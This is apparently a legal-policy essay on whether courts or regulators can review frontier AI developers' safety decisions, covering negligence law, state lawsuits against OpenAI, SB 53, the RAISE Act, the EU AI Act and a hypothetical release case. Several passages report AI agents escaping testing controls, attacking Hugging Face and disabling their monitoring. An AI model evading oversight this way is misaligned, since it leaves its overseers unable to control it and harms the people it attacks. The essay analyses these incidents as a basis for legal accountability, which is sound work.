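English courts defer more to professionals. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the treatment. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Courts apply the same test to other skilled professions, and it is quite similar to the irrationality ground in judicial review. A developer would still have to find a responsible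 body of opinion that supported its decision, despite the lack of scientific consensus that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

### Strangers, criminals and near misses

Negligence law can protect people who have no dealings with the company that harms them. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that a business owes a duty to anyone within the foreseeable zone of risk that its conduct creates. The claimant was a workman whose trenching machine had struck an underground power cable. A developer's safety framework would probably help a claimant establish this duty, because a company that tests its models for a danger can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

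Causation is harder to prove when a user commits the harmful act. Relatives of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University say ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment, and that one victim's widow says it cannot shield the company's conduct.

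The families can take some encouragement from an earlier Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother blamed a chatbot company for her teenage son's suicide. The federal judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let the claims about defects in the app's design proceed. The parties later settled, so the claims never reached a jury and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. If OpenAI won its argument that ChatGPT is not a product, the families would lose their design-defect claims but could still try to prove negligence.

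The need to prove harm is a more serious limit on the view. If a developer releases a model on poor evidence and by luck nobody is harmed, no court will examine the decision in a negligence case. Judicial review does not require proof of harm, so the Wednesbury cinema's owners could challenge the council's rule about children without proving that it had cost them anything. Negligence law also excludes some real losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A cyberattack by an AI system might well cause mainly financial losses of this kind. For the worst outcomes that developers' frameworks consider, such as mass casualties, damages would come too late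 and might exceed what the company could pay.

### Florida's suit and the eight states

Florida was the first state to sue. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the case against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has four counts under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and six others, for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders barring the defendants from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without their parents' consent.

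The gross negligence count comes closest to challenging a particular safety decision. Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions urged by its own scientists, and that Altman personally pushed to release GPT-4o, an earlier model, without sufficient safety review. In judicial review, a court could quash a decision just because the decision-maker failed to consider expert warnings. In this lawsuit, that failure would only be evidence of recklessness, and Florida must also prove that the release harmed people in the state. Under the design-defect count, jurors would weigh ChatGPT's risks against its benefits and consider whether OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. They would probably give a verdict without reasons, so other developers would learn little about what reasonable care requires.

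So far the litigation has mostly been about which court should hear the case. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where Cannon took it over. Florida called the move an attempt at delay. In September the judge sent the case back to state court without ruling on OpenAI's conduct. She found that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rely on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

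OpenAI denies responsibility for the university shooting and says it is cooperating with a separate criminal investigation that Florida opened in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The company has responded to the state more generally by saying it wants to work with governments on rules for the whole industry.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". These claims, like most of Florida's,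 concern how a released chatbot treats its users. They give a court little reason to examine a company's judgment about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or its decision to train the model at all.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to health or to safe passage along a road. Government lawyers can sue to end one without showing that it has injured any particular person, which avoids some of the difficulties of a negligence claim. The court weighs the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so again the judge decides what is reasonable. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger or pay for its removal.

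American courts disagree about how far nuisance reaches beyond traditional cases such as polluted rivers and blocked highways. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. The companies had to pay for the clean-up, but only for houses built before 1951. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The majority held that nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products, because a manufacturer does not control them after sale.

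The Oklahoma court's reasoning threatens Florida's nuisance claim, which concerns a product that millions of people use as they choose. It is much weaker against a claim about a developer's own testing, because a company that runs experimental models on its own computers controls them, or is supposed to. Such a company is fairly comparable to a factory that stores explosives beside a road. California has brought a claim about testing.

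### California and the Unfair Competition Law

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI had signed its memorandum with Bonta a year earlier, but he brought the case under the state's nuisance statute and Unfair Competition Law, which apply to any company.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Each word gives a court a different question:

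- A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. The statute in effect borrows the other law and lets the attorney general enforce it through this one.
- A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state need not prove that anyone was in fact deceived.
- Unfairness is the loosest of the three. Some California courts weigh the harm against the reasons for the practice, while others require a link to a policy that the legislature has already adopted.

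A court can stop the practice, order the company to return money it took, and impose civil penalties, but it cannot award damages. Judges decide these cases without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). A trial would therefore probably end in written findings about what OpenAI did, which other developers could read.

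In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that the company has told his office it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

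These allegations concern decisions that the public rarely sees, about testing conditions, monitoring and when to stop. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Breaking a company policy is not "unlawful" in the statute's sense, because the policy is not a law, but the breach could still help the state's case. If OpenAI told the public that it tested under strict controls but did not follow them, its statements were likely to deceive. California courts also admit an organisation's own safety rules as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what careful conduct would have been.

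A judge deciding whether OpenAI followed its policies would be doing something similar to a court checking whether an authority followed its governing statute, except that OpenAI can rewrite its policies. It can also promise less in public. The consumer claim alleges deception, so it is strongest against a company that has made detailed statements about safety and hard to bring against one that has said nothing. Bonta's lawsuit also draws on OpenAI's published findings about agents that disabled their monitoring, which might discourage other developers from publishing such research.

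OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness, though it is a fair argument for industry-wide rules. Pusateri added that since the attack OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta, however, says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

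This dispute shows one advantage of a lawsuit over a regulator's non-binding request. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. If the case survives OpenAI's initial legal objections, the state could obtain records of internal objections and discarded options that never appear in a system card. English judicial review rarely gives a claimant this much access to documents and testimony.

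### Suits by private groups, and one against slowing down

Nonprofits have also gone to court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued over the Hugging Face attack. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit together, extending the litigation beyond OpenAI.

Private groups face a stricter test of standing than attorneys general. To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court eased this requirement for organisations. It held that staff time a doctors' association had spent countering an insurer's policy could count as a loss, provided the association had not spent it merely to prepare for litigation. An AI safety group that diverted staff to deal with an incident might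 qualify on the same reasoning. To sue for public nuisance, a private person must normally show harm of a different kind from everyone else's. Expert groups can get standing more easily in English judicial review.

An antitrust suit filed on 18 September, by contrast, challenges an alleged agreement to slow down. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have given little weight to safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, since the statute assumes that competition is good for the public. Two developers that agree to pause might therefore risk liability even if both are right about the danger, while a developer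 that pauses on its own runs no such risk because it has made no agreement. If ordinary lawsuits are used to supervise safety decisions, some plaintiffs will ask courts to rule against cautious ones.

### Orders before trial

A developer may release several generations of models before a trial begins, so the value of these suits depends partly on whether a judge will act early. On 28 September Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI barred from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT. The state also objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person. Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly asked the government for such limits.

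Florida's motion did not cause OpenAI's September pause, which had begun eight days earlier. On the day of the motion, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) described the pause as already announced. No ruling on the motion has been publicly reported.

Federal courts take the test for such an order from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups said the US Navy's sonar harmed whales and had obtained limits on its use off California. The US Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged and held that a claimant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Florida's test is similar.

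The second requirement fits AI badly because the justices said in Winter that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. A catastrophe would be irreparable, but developers' thresholds deal with events that are very unlikely in any one year, so a judge who applied Winter literally could refuse to stop a release that carried a 1% chance of mass death. Florida relies on incidents that have already happened, such as the Hugging Face attack and an agent's access to an Australian health department site. OpenAI can reply that most of the thousands of incidents under investigation are not known to have caused real-world harm, as Walker and Lotz also report.

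State officials may find it easier than private claimants to get an injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that where a statute provides for an injunction and a public authority will probably win, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant then has to show that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A developer could probably make a serious argument for such harm if its competitors would overtake it during a halt.

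A judge who is convinced of the danger must still be able to write a precise order. Federal rules require an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and Florida's rules are much the same. People can go to prison for disobeying an injunction, so they need to know what would count as disobedience.

Music publishers ran into this problem in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, when they asked a federal court in California to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics while the case continued. Judge Eumi Lee refused on 25 March 2025. The complaint listed about 500 songs, but the proposed order covered a much larger and changing catalogue, and the publishers had not given Anthropic a workable way of knowing which lyrics it included. They had also failed to show irreparable harm, because Anthropic could pay any lost licence fees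 later. The two sides had already reached a narrower agreement, approved by the court, that Anthropic would keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics in Claude's answers, and its terms were clear because those safeguards were already in place.

Florida's demand for "independent safety guardrails" looks more like the request that Judge Lee refused. A court would have to decide who counts as independent, which dangers the guardrails must prevent and how well, and whether an updated model counts as a new one. It would in effect be writing a safety standard, with less technical help than a regulator has. It would also have no legal rule for how safe a model must be, whereas Judge Lee could at least use copyright law to determine what the publishers owned.

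A narrower order would be easier to draft and enforce. A judge could forbid a company from running hacking tests on any computer connected to the internet, or require it to tell the attorney general within a day of an agent's escape. To ask for such an order, a state has to know how the company runs its tests, and according to Bonta, OpenAI has refused to hand over that information.

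## The view that a statute should make safety decisions reviewable

Florida's suit against OpenAI lacks a legal rule on how safe a model must be, and California says it still lacks the company's internal documents. A legislature could address both problems by listing the decisions a developer must justify in writing, requiring the developer to keep its evidence, and letting someone ask a court whether the reasons are sound. No legislature appears to have done all of this, but California, New York and the European Union now regulate frontier developers directly, and their laws include some of these measures.

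### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, and review their assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

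The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose motto was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies power to check their claims.

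The Act requires developers to give few reasons for their safety decisions. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part, but it need not explain why those results justified the release. It must give a justification only when it redacts a document or materially changes its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and the justification, so as the Act is written, it could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

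Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than that in a day. Employees can get an injunction if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but the Act does not provide for an injunction against a release.

### The first complaint, and the first incident

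In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it placed in the "High" category for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53. The group said that a model in that category needed special safeguards to keep it from deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only where high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its staff had judged from proxy tests that the model lacked this ability, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also conceded that the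 framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear.

The outcome of a suit might depend on which part of SB 53 the attorney general used. A company that misdescribes its compliance has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Act provides no such defence for failing to comply, so a case on that ground would depend on what the framework meant. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty suit under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

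The Act also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill.

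When the California Attorney General sued over the attack in November, the caption of the complaint did not cite SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. That is a small fraction of SB 53's maximum penalty, but the Unfair Competition Law also allows injunctions.

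A plaintiff might be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the standards in a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalty, but the law preserves other remedies. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a company's violation of its safety framework is an "unlawful" practice that a judge can stop. If courts agreed, California would already have a modest form of review, limited to whether the company had followed its framework. A private plaintiff would still need to have lost money or property.

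### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It dropped the ban, brought the Act into line with SB 53, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended Act requires large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them,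 according to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules, which no California agency has under SB 53. The department may be able to require developers to give fuller reasons for a release without another statute.

Illinois has passed a similar law. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three states and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument against writing test protocols into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty to give reasons, which would apply in the same way whatever tests a company used.

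Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the providers cannot define these duties for themselves. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The provider must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU AI Office enforces these duties, and the Act gives members of the public no right to have a court review a release.

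The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a duty to give reasons. A company that signs the safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, must report to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, under what conditions that justification would fail, and how it decided to proceed. A court could use such a report to review the decision to release a model, but the company does not have to publish it in full.

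### Federal preemption

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warns that the RAISE Act could face a challenge from the Justice Department. But an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The government would have to persuade a court that the statute was invalid or persuade Congress to override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and no federal statute appears to have overridden the three states' laws since.

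A state law that let judges review releases would be more open to legal challenge than SB 53, because an order against a model used everywhere would affect the whole country. Challengers would argue that this burdens interstate commerce, and they might also raise free-speech objections. States have some room to pass laws that affect other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Congress could settle the matter by allowing or preempting such state laws.

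### Keeping to a plan and keeping risk reasonable

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given judges a harder task. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that carried such a risk. The attorney general could have sought an injunction. To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated and documented the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

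Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also singles out the largest models, but it omits SB 1047's duty of care. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but the rest of the Act doesn't require it. In California, that duty now comes from ordinary negligence law.

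Suppose a developer's framework allows a release if testers estimate the yearly chance of a disaster at below one in 1,000, and they estimate it at one in 2,000. If the law requires the developer to follow its framework, a judge checks whether the testers did the testing and whether their estimate was under the limit. If the law forbids unreasonable risk, the judge must decide whether a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of a disaster that might kill 10,000 people, an average of five deaths a year, is acceptable given the model's benefits.

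The drawback of enforcing a company's own plan is that the company can promise very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, discuss a similar choice between specific rules and general principles. Specific rules are easier to enforce than general principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. They recommend that regulators start with principles under close oversight and add rules over time, on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Few judges have a regulator's technical staff, which is a good reason to ask them a narrower question than whether the risk was reasonable.

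A statute could make safety decisions reviewable by forbidding a release unless the developer has concluded in writing that the risk is not unreasonable. A court would ask whether a rational developer could have reached that conclusion on the evidence. The developer would still judge the risk, but it could not avoid review by writing a lax framework, because the statute itself would require it to reach and defend the conclusion.

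### A precedent in employee benefits

American courts have reviewed private companies' decisions in much this way for decades. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires a company that refuses a benefit under a workplace plan to give specific written reasons and allow an internal appeal, after which the employee can sue. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that if the plan gives the company discretion, judges should ask only whether the company abused it. Lower courts generally apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, look mainly at the documents the company had when it decided, and often send the claim back to the company to decide again.

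*Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008) shows how judges review a decision by a company with a financial interest in the outcome. Wanda Glenn had left her job at the retailer Sears with a heart condition. MetLife, an insurer, both decided claims under Sears's disability plan and paid them. It encouraged Glenn to argue to the federal social security agency that she could not work, then disregarded the agency's finding in her favour when it stopped her benefits. It also emphasised one medical report that supported its decision over others that did not. The Supreme Court upheld a ruling for Glenn. It treated the insurer's conflict of interest as one factor in the review, which would matter less if a company had separated its claims staff from those concerned with its finances.

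Developers have the same conflict, and a court could weigh it the same way. It might defer more to a release decision by a safety committee that commercial managers cannot overrule, and less to one by an executive who had already given customers a launch date. But the precedent does not settle who should be able to sue. Glenn was seeking money under her own plan, whereas a dangerous release threatens people who have no particular claim on the company.

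### Choices for the drafter

A statute that covered only releases would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. But courts could not review every experiment a company runs. A workable list of reviewable decisions might include starting a very large training run, testing a model with its safeguards removed, finding that a model falls below a danger threshold, releasing it, and using it extensively in-house. The list should also include changes to the company's safety framework, because otherwise the company could avoid review by lowering its standard first.

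California could base the standard of review on its existing procedure for challenging administrative decisions. Under that procedure, a court asks whether the decision-maker proceeded as the law requires, whether its findings support the decision and whether evidence supports the findings. Judges already apply this test to some private bodies, including hospitals that exclude doctors and the university in *Boermeester*. The procedure covers only decisions for which the law requires a hearing, so the legislature would have to extend it to safety decisions.

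A statute would need a separate rule on what records companies must keep. SB 53 requires them to keep, for five years, unredacted versions of what they publish, but not the papers behind a decision. New York's original bill would have gone further by requiring test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Kierans and colleagues want risk standards to require documentation of trade-offs and the reasons for them. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies complied formally while practising "strategic overlooking" of awkward knowledge. A statute could require a signed statement of reasons, dated before the release, with the testers' objections attached. As in State Farm, the company could not rely in court on reasons it thought of later.

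Standing is probably the most contentious choice. If only the attorney general can sue, review depends on one elected official's budget and priorities. California has also tried letting anyone sue on the public's behalf. Its Unfair Competition Law allowed this until 2004, and some lawyers used that power to extract settlements from garages and restaurants. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which introduced the present limit on private suits.

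Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show concrete harm, and Congress cannot remove that requirement. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged more than 8,000 people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court allowed damages for the false flags only to the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses, because it found that the others had suffered no concrete harm. State courts do not have to follow that rule, so a state could give standing to expert organisations, require them to notify the attorney general first, and make them show an arguable case before the company has to respond. The state would also have to decide whether to let rival developers sue, since they know the technology best but would profit from delaying a competitor.

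Some of the evidence will be dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon could help someone else do the same. SB 53 lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A reviewing court would need to see the redacted passages, and in England it would need express power to keep them from the claimant. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges need Parliament's permission to run a trial on evidence that one side never sees. Parliament later gave that permission for national security cases, in which a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party's interests.

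The statute should also state when a court may stop a release while it considers the case. Most claims about rare disasters would fail the test from *Winter*, so a legislature could let judges weigh the size of the possible harm against its probability. It could also require companies to publish their reasons some days before a release, so that someone could sue while a court could still stop it.

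### A model that scores 58

Imagine a state that has passed such a law, and a developer, Larkfield, that has just released a new model. In its published framework, Larkfield tests each model on 100 hacking tasks. A model that completes 60 or more needs stronger safeguards before release. Larkfield has also promised to run "a full testing cycle" and to seek an outside evaluator's written views. An expert group seeks review, and the record shows the following:

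- Earlier testing cycles took eight weeks, and this one took three.
- The model's score rose from 49 in the first week to 54 in the second and 58 in the third, as testers found better ways to draw out its abilities.
- The testers wrote that the score would probably pass 60 and asked for more time.
- The evaluator received the model two days before a launch that Larkfield had already announced.
- With its last three models, Larkfield treated any score within five points of the threshold as having crossed it.
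- The release memo gives a single reason: "The model scored 58, below the threshold, so it needs no further safeguards."

**Misreading the framework.** Larkfield argues that a "full" cycle means running every test once, which takes three weeks. An English court would probably decide for itself what the words mean. In *Tesco Stores v Dundee City Council* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that a planning authority must follow the proper meaning of its published policy, even if it would prefer a different one. American courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own rules, but under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the rule must be genuinely ambiguous and the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment. Larkfield's reading first appeared in its lawyers' letter after the release, so it would probably fail either test. OpenAI would have had a better case over GPT-5.3-Codex, because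 it set out its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

The group's best ground is that the memo ignored evidence. It does not mention the testers' warning, which bears directly on whether the model is below the threshold. This closely matches the failure in *State Farm* to consider an important aspect of the problem. Larkfield could not defend itself by showing that the warning never reached the executives, because English law expects a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find the relevant information, as the House of Lords held in *Tameside* (1976). If the memo had discussed the warning and explained why the score was likely to level off, a judge would be reluctant to disagree.

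**Irrational inference.** Treat the 100 tasks as a random sample of the hacking tasks the model might face. The standard error of a score of 58%, which measures how far chance alone might move it, is

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

or about five percentage points. On that basis there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the model's true success rate is 60% or higher, even before allowing for the upward trend. The memo treats 58 as if it were exact. But Larkfield's framework sets the threshold by the measured score, and 58 is below 60, so an English judge might well find the conclusion harsh on the public but not irrational. An American judge might be more willing to hold that the explanation ran counter to the evidence, because the company's own testers expected the score to rise.

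Larkfield promised to seek the evaluator's views, so the court would ask whether it consulted properly. English courts apply principles from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The authority must consult while it can still change its mind, give enough information and time for a proper response, and consider the response conscientiously. Two days' access before an announced launch fails at least the requirements on timing. If neither a promise nor the statute had required consultation, the group would have no case on this ground, so a legislature that wants outside evaluation has to require it.

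**Unexplained departure from past practice.** Larkfield was free to drop its five-point margin, which was never in the framework. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons. Larkfield might have had a good reason, for instance that a new set of tasks produced more reliable scores, but it gave none, and the change favoured an early release.

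Under SB 53 as it stands, only the shortened cycle and the failed consultation could count as breaches of the framework. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. Ignoring the testers and dropping the margin would not be breaches unless Larkfield had made misleading statements about them.

Under the review statute, the court would remand the decision with a deadline, but it could not declare the model dangerous. Larkfield would have to finish the testing cycle, obtain the evaluator's views, answer the testers' warning and either restore the margin or explain why it had gone. Quashing the original decision would achieve little if the model stayed on sale, so the court would have to decide whether to add an injunction. American judges deciding whether to leave a faulty agency decision in force during a remand weigh the seriousness of the fault against the disruption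 of suspending the decision, a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993).

The judge could avoid a complete withdrawal by ordering Larkfield to apply the safeguards it already prescribes for models scoring 60 or more. That order would be precise enough to enforce and would let customers keep using the model. It would work only if Larkfield ran the model on its own computers and had not published the weights.

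If the score reached 63 after the full cycle, Larkfield's own framework would require the stronger safeguards permanently. If it stayed at 58, Larkfield could release the model again unchanged, provided it gave a coherent reason for dropping the margin. The court would have to uphold that decision even if the judge would have kept the margin.

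## The view that courts should review a regulator and not the developer

The judge in the Larkfield example had to settle an argument about hacking tests without any technical staff. In most dangerous industries, the law avoids this by putting a regulator between the company and the court. The regulator's experts examine the company's evidence, the regulator makes a decision and gives reasons, and a court reviews that decision. Courts don't have to extend judicial review to a private company, because a regulator already has a statute that limits its powers, a duty to act fairly and a record of what it considered. The regulator can also compare one developer's tests with another's, which a judge hearing a single case cannot do. But the arrangement works only if the regulator makes a decision that someone can challenge.

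### Brokers, FINRA and the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation, is the first regulator American stockbrokers answer to. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the industry polices itself under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

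In 2006 John Saad, a manager at a brokerage firm in Atlanta, cancelled a business trip to Memphis but claimed expenses for it with forged receipts. His case went up the chain:

- A FINRA panel barred him from the industry, and FINRA's internal appeal body agreed.
- The SEC considered the facts afresh. It could have cancelled or reduced the sanction, but not increased it. It upheld the ban.
- A federal appeal court reviewed the SEC's decision, accepting any factual findings that substantial evidence supported. In 2013 the judges sent the case back because the SEC had ignored mitigating factors, such as the fact that Saad's employer had already fired him.

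The SEC weighed those factors and kept the ban, which the court finally upheld in 2020. The judges never reviewed FINRA directly, although FINRA had made the original decision.

The Constitution may also require the SEC's supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision. A law that let private evaluators veto the release of an AI model would need similar government review.

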